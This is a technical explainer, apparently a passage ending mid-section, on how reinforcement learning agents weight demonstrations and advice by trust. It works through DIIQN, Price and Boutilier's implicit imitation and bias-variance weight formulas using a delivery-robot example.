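# Weighting Demonstrations by Trust When the Expert Cannot Be Checked

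## What does it mean to weight guidance by trust?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error, with a numerical reward as feedback. In imitation learning, the agent learns from the behaviour of someone who already does the task. Many systems combine the two, and each needs a way to decide how far to follow guidance from others and how far to follow its own experience. Guidance includes demonstrations, advice on actions and judgements of behaviour. A trust weight is a number that scales the influence of this guidance.

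Most papers call the source of guidance an "expert" or a "mentor". "Demonstrator" is a safer word because it doesn't imply that the source is good. A demonstrator can be right in some situations and wrong in others, and the agent often cannot tell which.

### A robot at a junction

A delivery robot has to get back to its charging dock. Its *state* is the square it stands on, and its *actions* are moves to neighbouring squares. Each move brings a reward of −1 and reaching the dock brings +20. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. At one junction the left corridor leads to the dock in 6 moves and the right corridor in 7, so going left is worth 20 − 6 = 14 and going right is worth 13. A *value estimate*, or Q-value, is the agent's guess at such a total. Price and Boutilier (2011), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, define it as the value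 of taking an action in a state and then carrying on in a given way. (They also shrink each reward a little for every step of delay, which the example leaves out.)

The robot starts without these numbers and has to explore to get them, which means trying actions that don't currently look best. Each try uses moves that it could have spent exploiting what it already knows. A common method is ε-greedy, in which the robot acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

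The demonstrator is a caretaker who has walked the building for years. The left corridor once had a heavy door that added two moves. Someone removed the door, but the caretaker never noticed, still thinks the left corridor takes 8 moves, and so always goes right. Nothing has changed in the south wing, where the caretaker's routes are the best available.

The simplest way to use the caretaker is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to predict the caretaker's action in each recorded state, much like training a classifier. A cloned robot will always turn right at the junction and waste a move on every trip. The recordings can't correct this because they contain no rewards. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes this as a performance ceiling. In its experiments on small Atari-style games with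 deliberately mediocre demonstrators, the better of several imitation methods came close to the demonstrators' level, but none passed it. An agent that also learned from its own reward performed well beyond that level.

*Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) treats the demonstrations as an upper bound on what a purely imitating policy can reach. That claim is too strong. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model can outperform the single expert it learned from if the expert's mistakes are uniformly random and the model always gives its most probable answer. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom had only a fifth of the facts right. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly because the experts' wrong answers varied, which left the correct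 answer as the most common one. But the experimenters had made the errors independent. If all the experts made the same mistake, the most common answer would be wrong too.

Learning alone has a different drawback, which is that it can be slow. Suppose a corridor has 20 squares, each square offers two actions, the wrong one sends the robot back to the start, and the only reward is at the far end. Until the robot finds that reward, all its value estimates are equal, so it picks at random, and a random run succeeds about once in a million tries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses this type of problem, called a "combination lock", to show that ε-greedy exploration can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the task. It also proves that a guide reduces the growth to polynomial if it visits the states that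 an optimal policy would visit, even if its actions there are far from optimal. So it may be worth following a demonstrator to a state even when its actions there aren't worth copying. Ordinary mazes are easier than combination locks, but a demonstrator can still save time. In one maze that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis built, an agent learning alone took 121,000 steps to reach optimal performance, while one that could draw on a demonstrator's route took 43,000.

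### Reliability, trust weight and confidence

The reliability of guidance is how often, or how nearly, it is right in a given state. The trust weight is a number inside the agent, and it can differ greatly from that reliability. The simulation in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025) sets the two separately, using ρ for how often the student consults a teacher and ω for how often the teacher's advice is correct. The student acts on whatever advice it receives, so a teacher with a high ρ and a low ω influences the student far more than its reliability justifies.

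Reliability also depends on who is learning from the guidance. Price and Boutilier point out that a mentor can mislead an observer whose abilities are different. For example, a caretaker's short cut down a flight of stairs is a bad route for a robot on wheels.

Research on how people rely on machines has terms for such mismatches, and they also apply to machines that rely on people. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See separate trust (an attitude) from reliance (a behaviour), and both from what the trusted system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. One of their examples of overtrust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew relied on a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They also ask whether trust is *specific*, meaning that it differs between the system's functions. A single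 overall opinion of the caretaker has no specificity, so it will be wrong either in the south wing or at the junction.

Confidence is the agent's estimate of how accurate its own knowledge is, so the term is clear only when we specify what the confidence is in. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014), which uses a driving simulator, means the agent's confidence in its own choice of action. The agent stops and asks for a demonstration when that confidence falls below a threshold, or when the current state is too far from anything the teacher has demonstrated. The algorithm does not evaluate the teacher and records every demonstration as the correct action. If the teacher is inconsistent, the agent's confidence drops and it asks the same teacher for more demonstrations. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, by contrast, use "confidence mechanism"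 for a method that computes how much the demonstrator should count, which is a trust weight.

### What the agent can test

The harm a wrong weight does depends on what the agent can find out for itself. At the junction, it can find out nearly everything. If it goes left a few times and adds up the rewards, it will discover the caretaker's mistake. Guidance of this kind only has to be good enough to start from, but it can still make learning worse. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent learned the basic version of the video game Kangaroo almost perfectly on its own, but did markedly worse after the experimenters added the seemingly harmless advice to go up whenever it stood on a ladder.

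Other guidance could be tested, but only at the risk of serious damage. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) uses a grid that contains a hole and an adviser who marks that square as probably bad and states how uncertain that opinion is. A simulated agent can fall into the hole any number of times, but the delivery robot could test a warning about an open stairwell only once, because the fall would wreck it. Trials on physical robots are also slow, and someone has to reset the scene after each one, as *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* notes.

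And some guidance the agent cannot test at all. Suppose the caretaker remarks that visitors find one of the corridors more pleasant to share with a robot. The robot's reward consists of moves and docks. It can drive either corridor a thousand times and no number will come back that bears on the remark. The same happens whenever a person's judgement *is* the reward, since the agent then has nothing to hold the judgement against. (Whether it could still infer reliability from the pattern of the judgements is a hard problem of its own.)

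### Where the weight goes

One place for a trust weight is the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis compute one loss from the demonstrator's moves, another from the agent's own, and add them up:

L = Φ · L(demonstrator) + (1 − Φ) · L(own)

Φ lies between 0 and 1, and at 0 the agent learns only from itself. The method recomputes Φ for every training sample, partly from how often the agent has already trained near that state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a coarser version, which ranks whole demonstrations by the reward they earned and gives the better ones more weight. This requires rewards for the demonstrations, so it doesn't help with guidance the agent cannot test.

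A weight can also be the probability of following advice at the moment of acting. DAgger, a standard imitation algorithm, gives the demonstrator control with a probability that shrinks over successive rounds of training. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives safer behaviour early in training as one reason. The probability follows a schedule and does not depend on whether the demonstrator is right. The demonstrator also keeps supplying the actions the robot is trained to copy, so a robot that does all the driving still learns from the demonstrator to turn right at the junction.

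Finally, an agent can treat guidance as evidence and put the weight into its assumption about how accurate the person is. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, assume that an adviser suggests an action with probability proportional to exp(λQ), where Q is the action's value and λ is the rationality parameter. With λ = 0 the suggestions are random. At the junction, where left is worth 14 and right 13, an adviser with λ = 1 would suggest left 73% of the time, and one with λ = 5 more than 99% of the time. An agent that hears "right" therefore learns a lot if it assumes λ = 5 and nothing if it assumes λ = 0. The same formula can be used when a person says which of two finished routes was better.

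It matters where trust is applied. Asmar and Kochenderfer tested a weak adviser (true λ of 1) in Tag, a pursuit game on a grid where the agent usually cannot see its target. An agent without advice scored −10.7 per round. An agent that followed every suggestion scored −13.7, and one that followed only half of them scored −12.7. An agent that treated the suggestions as evidence from a source with λ = 1 scored −8.0, so the advice contained usable information even though following it directly lowered the score. Assuming the wrong accuracy can remove this benefit. In one version of RockSample, a game about collecting good rocks, an agent that treated the same weak adviser as a strong one (λ = 5) scored 15.0, against 21.6 with no advice.

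The parameter λ describes only random slips around the true values, not consistent mistakes. The caretaker goes right every time because of a door that no longer exists. An agent that assumes a high λ will treat this consistency as strong evidence that right is better.

### A benchmark for the weight

Slips and fixed misconceptions have names in statistics, variance and bias, and with them one can work out what the weight ought to be in a simple case. Say the robot wants the value of going left. Its own estimate, from a few noisy trips, is right on average and has variance A. The caretaker's estimate has variance E and is off by b on average. The errors of the two are independent. The robot gives the caretaker's estimate a weight w and its own 1 − w. The expected squared error of the mixture is then

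w²(E + b²) + (1 − w)²A

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w(E + b²) = (1 − w)A, and so

w = A / (A + E + b²)

*Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour et al., 2022) gives a more general form of this result, with a term for errors that are not independent. A robot would need that term if it took some of its value estimates from the caretaker's trips. *Estimands and their Estimators for Clinical Trials Impacted by the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) uses the same weight to combine trial data from before the pandemic with possibly distorted data from during it.

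| Own variance A | Demonstrator's variance E | Bias b | Best weight on demonstrator | Squared error, mixture | Squared error, own estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4/9 ≈ 0.44 | 2.22 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the weight has dropped to 0.2 because the robot has improved, although the caretaker is exactly as good as in the first. A low trust weight therefore does not by itself mean that the demonstrator is poor. The middle row shows that even a biased caretaker should get nearly half the weight while the robot's own estimate is poor. Averaging over many caretakers would shrink E, as it did with the 100 simulated experts, but it would not change a shared b. With A = 4 and b = 2, the weight could never rise above 0.5, however many caretakers were included.

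Suppose the robot uses a weight of 0.8 everywhere because that is right for the south wing. At the junction the caretaker undervalues the left corridor by 2, so the mixed estimate averages 14 − 0.8 × 2 = 12.4. That is below the 13 for going right, and the robot takes the wrong turn. With the weight of 4/9 the average is 13.1, and it goes left. The squared error is also higher with the fixed weight, 3.36 instead of 2.22, and it grows quickly with b. Once b exceeds about 2.2, a robot with a fixed weight of 0.8 would do better to ignore the caretaker. At b = 4 its squared error is 11, against 4 for its own estimate alone.

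The weight has to vary with the state because b does. If b is 0 in half the states and 4 in the other half, the best single weight is 4/13, or about 0.31. In the states where b is 0, that weight gives a squared error of 2.0, compared with 0.8 for a weight chosen for those states alone. In the states where b is 4, the error is also slightly higher than it would be with a separate weight.

To use the formula, the robot needs to know A, E and b, but it usually knows none of them. The bias b is the hardest of the three to estimate. The obvious estimate is the gap between the caretaker's estimate and the robot's own, but if their errors are independent, that gap has variance A + E, so the bias is at least as hard to estimate as the value the robot is trying to learn. If A = 4, E = 1 and the caretaker has no bias, the squared gap averages 5. A robot that used 5 as its estimate of b² would set the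 weight at 0.4, half of what it should be.

Oberst and colleagues also explain that, without further assumptions, no rule for choosing the weight from the data beats the agent's own estimate at every level of bias. In one of their simulations, with equally noisy sources, the simplest rule stopped helping once the bias reached about two standard errors of the unbiased estimate. Most of the rules they compared performed worst when the bias was three to five standard errors, which is large enough to do harm but still hard to detect.

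All of this assumes that the robot has its own estimate to compare with the guidance. It has no such estimate for the remark about what visitors find pleasant, which is equivalent to letting A grow without limit. The best weight then approaches 1 regardless of the size of b, and there is no gap between the two estimates that might reveal the bias.

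## How can an agent set the weight from its own training?

An agent usually has none of the three numbers that the benchmark formula needs. The Deep Implicit Imitation Q-Network (DIIQN), which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis presented in its current form in November 2025, instead uses numbers that training already produces. These are the values the agent currently assigns to the demonstrator's action and to its own, the number of times it has trained near the state, and a measure of how well it has inferred the demonstrator's action.

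DIIQN extends the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a standard algorithm in which a neural network estimates the Q-value of every action. A DQN agent acts by the ε-greedy rule, stores each step in a replay memory and trains on random batches from that memory. For each stored step, training moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards a target, which is the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state (γ is a discount factor just below 1). DIIQN changes only the training, so the agent still acts on its own Q-values and the demonstrator never chooses actions for it.

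### Inferring the demonstrator's actions

"Implicit" here means that the agent sees the demonstrator's states but not the actions, as in a film of the caretaker walking through the building. To learn from the states, the agent has to fill in the missing actions from its own experience.

Suppose the film shows the caretaker on square 12 and then on square 13. Whenever the robot moves, it compares its own squares before and after the move with each recorded pair. If the match is closer than any earlier one, the robot labels the recorded pair with its own action and stores the distance between the two pairs. Once the robot has driven east from 12 to 13, the distance is zero and the label is "east". The agent can start by moving at random so that the first labels aren't pure guesses. In the Atari-style games, this warm-up lasts 20,000 steps.

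The agent also has to find recordings relevant to its current situation. It looks up the five demonstrator states nearest to its own, discards any that aren't similar enough, and picks one of the rest at random. If none remain, it learns from that step as an ordinary DQN would. Otherwise, it stores its own step and the demonstrator's together.

This depends on a good measure of distance. In the mazes, ordinary Euclidean distance between normalised coordinates is enough. In the games, the agent sees several 10 × 10 grids, one per type of object, and the player may occupy a single cell while enemies fill dozens. A plain count of differing cells would barely reflect the player's position, so Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give sparse grids more weight.

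### The three parts of Φ

The *value gap* compares the demonstrator's inferred action a_d with the action a that the agent took, both in the demonstrator's state s_d:

G = σ(β · [Q(s_d, a_d) − Q(s_d, a)])

σ is the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how steeply it rises. G is above one half when the demonstrator's action looks better and below when it looks worse.

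These values mean little in a part of the state space where the network has hardly trained. The *count discount* therefore scales G down according to c, the training count of the demonstrator's state:

w = log(1 + min(c, c_max)) / log(1 + c_max)

It rises from 0 to 1 as the count approaches a ceiling c_max. The count goes up when the agent trains on that demonstrator state, and also when the state was among the similar neighbours but lost the random draw. (The printed pseudocode counts only the state drawn.)

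Finally, the *inference score* is 1 minus the distance attached to the inferred action, divided by the largest distance possible. It acts as a cap:

Φ = min(G · w, inference score)

Φ then goes into the mixed loss from the previous section, Φ · L(demonstrator) + (1 − Φ) · L(own).

### A worked example

The last three columns give Φ for three value gaps. β is 1, the ceiling is the 150,000 that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use in the games, and the inference score is assumed to be high enough not to matter.

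| Training count | Count discount | Gap +2 (G = 0.88) | Gap 0 (G = 0.50) | Gap −2 (G = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 386 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 150,000 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The logarithm makes the discount very front-loaded. It gets halfway in 386 updates and needs another 149,614 for the rest.

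The discount also pulls the weight towards 0 rather than one half, so an agent that can't yet compare two actions learns from its own step instead of treating them as equal. Until about 870 updates, a demonstrator whose action looks better by 2 gets less weight than one whose action looks equal gets in a fully trained region. The benchmark formula does the opposite, giving the demonstrator most weight while the agent's own estimate is poor, and researchers disagree about which way counts should move the weight. There is a decent argument for caution in this method, though, because the demonstrator's action is guessed and its reward, as we'll see, is doubtful, while the agent's own step has a known action and a real reward.

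Another complication is that the count is kept for each state, not for each action. Suppose the gap stays at 0 for the first 386 draws of a state. The values of Φ over those draws add up to the equivalent of about 81 full updates for the demonstrator's step and about 305 for the agent's own step. The discount is then 0.5 for the whole comparison, even though the network has been trained much less on the demonstrator's step.

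The sigmoid also depends on the units of reward. At the junction, a well-trained robot that went left would compute a gap of −1 and a G of 0.27. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would make the gap −10 and G practically zero, although the problem would be the same. β has to compensate for the scale of the rewards, but the published hyperparameter tables don't list a value for it.

The gap can be positive, giving the demonstrator more than half the weight (G > 0.5), only if the agent's recorded action does not currently have the highest Q-value in that state. This can happen when the agent was exploring at random, when its Q-values have changed since it took the step, or when its own state differed from the demonstrator's in a way that matters.

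### Learning from a step without copying it

In DIIQN, the demonstrator's loss has the same form as the agent's own loss and trains the network to predict the value of the demonstrator's action. It isn't a cloning loss, so a high Φ doesn't mean "copy the demonstrator".

In the film, the caretaker turns right at the junction. Training on that step moves the robot's estimate for "right" towards its true value, 13, and no term in the loss pushes "right" above "left". Giving a mistaken demonstrator a high weight therefore mainly wastes updates on the right corridor that the robot could have used to learn about the left one. I suspect that much of the method's tolerance for poor demonstrators comes from this choice of loss and would remain even with a fairly crude weight.

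### Results in five small games

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis tested DIIQN on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games: Asterix, Breakout, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The demonstrators were DQN agents whose training stopped at a chosen mediocre score. Each contributed two complete episodes, and together they supplied 100,000 recorded steps. DIIQN and plain DQN then trained for 5 million steps with the same settings, ten runs each.

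DIIQN finished 24 to 130% above DQN in four of the games. In Freeway the two learned at about the same pace. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that Freeway is easy enough for DQN alone and that the weight, Φ, fell accordingly. But they show Φ over the course of training only for Space Invaders, and the Freeway curves would look the same if Φ had stayed high and the guidance had been useless.

DIIQN also gets 100,000 steps of extra data from trained players in this comparison, while DQN gets none. The comparison therefore shows that the data and the method together help. Measuring the weight's own contribution would require a version of DIIQN with the same data and a constant Φ of, say, 0.5, which the experiments don't include.

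In Space Invaders, the demonstrators scored 95. DIIQN scored 115 with 15,000 recorded steps, 170 with 30,000, and 186 with 100,000. The similarity threshold mattered about as much. When the agent accepted demonstrator states that were 85% similar to its own, it scored 126, compared with 186 at 97%. A difference of one cell can change the right move in this game, so a roughly similar state may require a different action.

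Φ rose steeply for the first 1.5 million of the 5 million steps, stayed level for about a million, and then fell to nearly zero. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis regard this as the ideal pattern, in which the agent waits until its values are sound, uses the demonstrator, and then no longer needs it.

The end of that curve is hard to reconcile with the formula. Training counts never fall, and neither do inference scores, because the agent replaces a label only when it finds a closer match. The decline must therefore come from the value gap. Whenever the agent and the demonstrator choose the same action, the gap is 0 and G is one half. For Φ to average nearly zero, the two would have to disagree almost everywhere, which seems unlikely in a game with only a handful of actions. Perhaps the curve counts steps without a similar demonstrator state as zeros. Such steps would become more common as the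 agent improves, because a skilled agent reaches stages of the game that a mediocre demonstrator never did. In that case, part of the decline would reflect a shortage of relevant recordings rather than a judgement about their quality.

### Demonstrators with different moves

A robot on wheels can't follow the caretaker down the stairs, but it may be able to rejoin the same route further on. An extension called HA-DIIQN searches for such detours. If the inference error for a recorded step stays high, the agent treats the step as infeasible and searches its replay memory for a short sequence of its own moves that rejoins the demonstrator's path. It then trains on the first move of that detour. Because this action doesn't have to be inferred, Φ omits the inference score and is just G · w.

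In the maze from the previous section, HA-DIIQN learned in 43,000 steps, compared with 121,000 for DQN and 90,000 for plain DIIQN, which could use only the moves that the agent and the demonstrator shared. In a maze with a rolling ball, where the only shared move was standing still, HA-DIIQN scored 0.95 after 211,000 steps. DIIQN did no better than DQN there, and both needed about 300,000 steps to reach 0.83.

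The 2025 paper *Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning in Heterogeneous Action Settings*, by Chrysomallis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, used an earlier version of the method with a hard switch, which trained on either the agent's loss or the demonstrator's, whichever involved the smaller change in Q-values. With that switch, DIIQN solved the maze after 3,760 episodes, 4% fewer than DQN's 3,900. With Φ the reduction is 26%, measured in steps, and the results vary less between runs. This rough comparison is encouraging for the new mechanism as a whole, but it doesn't show which part helped, because the value gap, the counts, the inference score and the blending were all introduced together.

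### The borrowed reward

The demonstrator's loss requires a reward, but a recording of states contains none. The published formula uses the reward from the agent's own step. This substitution dates from the original 2023 version, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Imitation for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving*, in which Chrysomallis, Troullinos and colleagues state that the demonstrator's reward is unknown and use the agent's instead.

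This would have been harmless in the 2003 work by Price and Boutilier that inspired the method. In their model, the reward depends only on the state, so two agents in the same state earn the same reward whichever action they take. In many games and in the delivery task, the reward also depends on the action.

Suppose the robot is one square from the dock and drives in, which earns −1 + 20 = 19. In the matching recording, the caretaker walks past the dock to a square two moves away from it, where the robot's best total would be 18. The correct target for the caretaker's action is −1 + 18 = 17, but the borrowed reward makes it 19 + 18 = 37, about twice what any route from that square can earn. The target can also be too low. If the robot drove past and the caretaker went to the dock, it is −1 when it should be 19.

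Over many samples, the demonstrator's action is credited with the average reward of the actions the agent took nearby. This does little damage where most steps earn the same reward, as in a maze away from the goal, but more where rewards are frequent and depend on a well-timed action. If the code follows the printed formula, these errors also enter the Q-values that the value gap compares.

### Judging a demonstrator with values learned from it

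Even when the rewards are correct, the rating is circular, because the network that rates the demonstrator's actions has trained partly on the demonstrator's steps. This is most worrying when the demonstration leads to states the agent has never visited. The network has to extrapolate the value of such a state, and if its estimate is too high, it overrates the demonstrator's action, which then gains weight. The agent's own experience will correct the mistake only once the agent visits that state.

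Such value comparisons predate DIIQN. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) introduced the Q-filter, which copies a demonstrated action only if the critic (the network that estimates values) rates it above the agent's own. When *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) tried the filter on robot tasks, all the results got worse. One suggested reason was that the critic's early errors had weakened useful guidance. This supports distrusting the critic early in training, although the 2023 paper's remedy was a demonstration weight that starts high and shrinks.

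*Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2025) tests the Q-filter under harsher conditions. A simulated robot arm received 100 demonstrations of a pick-and-place task, one from an expert and 99 random. With the filter, it did worse than it did learning without demonstrations. The paper's method trains ten critics and uses the spread of their estimates to calculate the probability that a demonstrated action is better than the agent's own. It then weights the demonstration by that probability. This method performed well at every level of demonstration quality tested. On a block-stacking task with good demonstrations, it succeeded 84% of the time, and a variant that also uses the size of the advantage reached 92%. A Q-filter that used the average of ten critics succeeded only 14% of the time, so having more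 critics was not enough by itself.

A small calculation shows the difference from DIIQN. If the value gap is 2 and the estimates for both actions have a standard deviation of 2, the probability that the demonstrator's action is better is 76%. If the standard deviations are 0.5, it is 99.8%. DIIQN's sigmoid gives 0.88 in both cases and uses the training count as a proxy for uncertainty. The count is a rough proxy, because 1,000 updates may be enough to estimate the value of an empty corridor precisely but not the value of a crowded junction.

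Other results suggest that the circularity is often tolerable. In *AWLS* (2026), a critic trained on an even mixture of clean and noisy robot demonstrations gave the clean actions 2.1 to 2.6 times as much weight as the noisy ones. In *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, Wang and Wang (2026) had a robot compare its own action with a recorded one, often a human correction, and imitate whichever had the higher Q-value. The robot learned to insert a USB plug with 99% success in 30 minutes, while an established method took about five hours. They concede that noisy Q-values early in training can lead the robot to imitate the wrong action, and they report no run that isolates the effect of the selection rule.

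Both of these critics learn from rewards for the recorded actions. Wang and Wang's critic, for instance, trains on the total reward that followed each recorded action, so a human correction gets credit for its results. DIIQN has no such rewards for the demonstrator's steps.

### How much the inference score protects

The inference score is meant to keep badly inferred actions from influencing training, but it is a weak safeguard. It divides the error by the largest possible distance, and few pairs of states are nearly that far apart. Two points drawn at random from a normalised space with many dimensions are typically about 0.4 of the maximum distance apart, so even a completely unrelated match would score about 0.6. The score is only a cap, so it matters only when it falls below G · w, and that product never exceeds 0.5 for two equally good actions.

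A label can also be wrong even when its error is zero. The MinAtar games sometimes override the agent's action and repeat the previous one. For example, the agent may choose "left" but the game repeats "right". If the outcome exactly matches a recording, the recording gets the label "left" with an error of zero. The label then stays, because no later match can be closer.

### Mediocre networks and mistaken people

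None of the experiments used human demonstrators. The demonstrators in the games had learned with the same algorithm, rewards and view of the screen as the agent, and were worse because they had trained for less time. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that mediocre players differ more from one another than excellent ones do, and they consider this variety a benefit. It also makes the problem easier, because demonstrators with independent errors are easy to improve on, as the 100 simulated experts were. People may share errors, as the caretakers of a building would if they were all wrong about the same door. They may also want something other than what the reward measures, and then a low value gap would indicate different aims rather than a lack of skill.

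### Whether the training count matters

Only one experiment varies the count discount. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis compared ceilings of 100,000, 150,000 and 225,000 in Space Invaders. The lowest ceiling gave a slightly higher final score but much more variation between runs. They attribute the variation to trusting the Q-values too early, and recommend the higher ceilings.

However, the logarithm makes these settings almost the same. At any count, the discounts for the lowest and highest ceilings differ by less than 0.07. Most states also don't get near the ceiling. Five million training steps with batches of 32 make 160 million samples, and each can raise at most five counts. Across 100,000 demonstrator states, the average count is therefore at most 8,000. At that count, the discount is 0.78 with the lowest ceiling and 0.73 with the highest. It would be surprising if such a small change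 made training much less stable. With ten runs per setting, one standard deviation has to be about twice another before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the difference.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also warn that a very high ceiling would severely restrict the demonstrator's influence. By their formula, raising the ceiling tenfold to 1.5 million would lower the discount at 8,000 updates from 0.75 to 0.63.

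The dataset experiment changes the counts more than the ceiling experiment does. With 15,000 recorded steps instead of 100,000, the same number of updates falls on fewer states, so the average count can reach 53,000 and the discount can reach 0.91. But the amount of guidance also changes, so the two effects can't be separated using the scores.

Setting the ceiling to 1 would be an easy, direct test. The discount would then reach its full value after one update, which in effect removes the count from the formula. No published run of DIIQN does this, and none reverses the discount so that a low count raises the demonstrator's weight.

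## Should an inexperienced agent trust a demonstrator more or less?

DIIQN's count discount gives a demonstrator less weight where the agent has trained little, whereas many methods for taking advice do nearly the reverse. Suppose the delivery robot enters a wing it has never visited, so its training count there is near zero, and the caretaker knows the way. DIIQN would give the caretaker's recorded moves a weight of zero, because the robot's value estimates are too poor to compare those moves with its own. A robot built to ask for advice would consult the caretaker at almost every square, because it has no idea where to go.

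### Separate counts for mentor and observer

Price and Boutilier, whose 2003 work inspired DIIQN, keep one set of counts for the mentor (the demonstrator) and another for the observer (the agent). As in DIIQN, the observer sees the mentor's states but not its actions. The observer builds a model from these observations and its own moves. The model is a table of how likely each state is to follow another. The observer knows the reward of every state in advance, so it can calculate values from the model.

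The standard equation for such values, the Bellman equation, sets the value of a state to its reward plus the discounted value of what comes next under the best action. Price and Boutilier add the mentor's move as one more option:

V(s) = R(s) + γ · max{ maxₐ Σ Pr_o(s, a, t) · V(t), Σ Pr_m(s, t) · V(t) }

Pr_o(s, a, t) is the estimated probability that the observer's action a leads from s to t, and Pr_m(s, t) is the estimated probability that the mentor moves from s to t. Both sums run over all next states t. Recalculating V(s) in this way is called an "augmented Bellman backup".

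If the observer's estimates were perfect, the extra term would change nothing, because the observer can also take the mentor's action and the inner maximum already covers it. The term helps early on because the observer has far more data about the mentor's actions. A mentor repeats much the same route, while a beginner spreads its visits over the whole map and every action in each state. In a maze whose solution took 133 steps, an observer built a reliable value function in about 20,000 steps, compared with around 200,000 for an agent without a mentor.

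As with DIIQN, the observer can learn from the mentor without copying it. The observer uses its own rewards to value each of the mentor's moves, so a bad move produces a low term that doesn't affect the maximum. Price and Boutilier even tested a mentor with a different destination, whose path ran through a shortcut lined with squares that sent any agent stepping on them back to the start. The observer and an agent without a mentor both settled on a long route at first, but the observer later found the shortcut and almost doubled its rate of reaching the goal.

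### Comparing lower bounds

The extra term becomes dangerous in states that the mentor rarely or never visits, where Pr_m is little more than the observer's initial guess. Price and Boutilier express that guess as a Dirichlet prior, which works like giving each possible next state some imaginary visits and adding the real ones as they happen. The estimated probability of a next state is its share of all these visits, and the estimate becomes less uncertain as the total grows.

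The observer converts this into an uncertainty σ in the value of each option. It then subtracts c·σ, where c is a constant, from each value to get a lower bound, and uses the model with the higher bound. It stores that model's ordinary estimate, not the bound.

In the following example, a move leads to a square worth 10 or to one worth 0. Each outcome starts with one imaginary visit, c is 5, and the example leaves out discounting and the reward of the current square.

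| Evidence about the move | Estimated value | σ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square A, robot: 2 tries, both successful | 7.5 | 1.94 | −2.2 |
| Square A, mentor: 50 moves seen, 45 successful | 8.8 | 0.44 | 6.7 |
| Square B, robot: 20 tries, none successful | 0.5 | 0.43 | −1.7 |
| Square B, mentor: never seen there | 5.0 | 2.89 | −9.4 |

On square A the robot uses the mentor's model, because it has barely tried the move itself. On square B the mentor's estimated value is 5.0, about ten times as high as the robot's, but it comes entirely from the imaginary visits, so the robot uses its own model. The mentor's influence therefore increases when the robot has a low count and decreases when the mentor does.

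Price and Boutilier tested this comparison on a 10 × 10 grid with a goal worth 1 in the far corner. They placed four islands worth 5 each in the middle, with obstacles around them. Agents could move only north, south, east or west, so no agent could reach an island. But the observer's prior allowed the mentor to move diagonally as well, so the islands looked reachable from the squares at their corners. The mentor walked around the outside of the obstacles and never provided evidence against this.

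The observer consistently got stuck near the islands when c was 0, which switches off the test, and consistently escaped when c was 5. The false values still appeared at first, but they faded as the observer tried its own moves. It then performed only slightly worse than an agent without a mentor.

The mentor in this experiment was an expert, and the observer's mistake was in what it assumed about places the mentor avoided. The test detects when the observer has too little data about the mentor, but not when the mentor has different abilities. A robot on wheels could watch a caretaker climb the stairs many times, become very confident about where they lead, and keep returning to the bottom step. Price and Boutilier handle this by also testing whether any of the observer's own actions has the same effect as the mentor's. Until there is enough data for that test, the observer assumes that it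 can copy the mentor. If this makes a state look too valuable, the observer keeps going back there and collects the data that will correct the mistake. Early trust can correct itself in this way when the agent acts on it and a failed attempt does little harm.

### Asking for advice when visits are few

In da Silva, Glatt and Costa (2017), in *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, there is no designated teacher. Several agents learn together from scratch, and each can ask the others which action to take. With n as an agent's number of visits to a state, the probabilities of asking for advice and of giving it on request are

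P(ask) = (1 + υₐ)^(−√n)

P(give) = 1 − (1 + υ_g)^(−log₂ n)

The constants υₐ and υ_g set how quickly the probabilities change. With both at 0.5, as in the experiments, they are:

| Visits to the state | Probability of asking | Probability of giving advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

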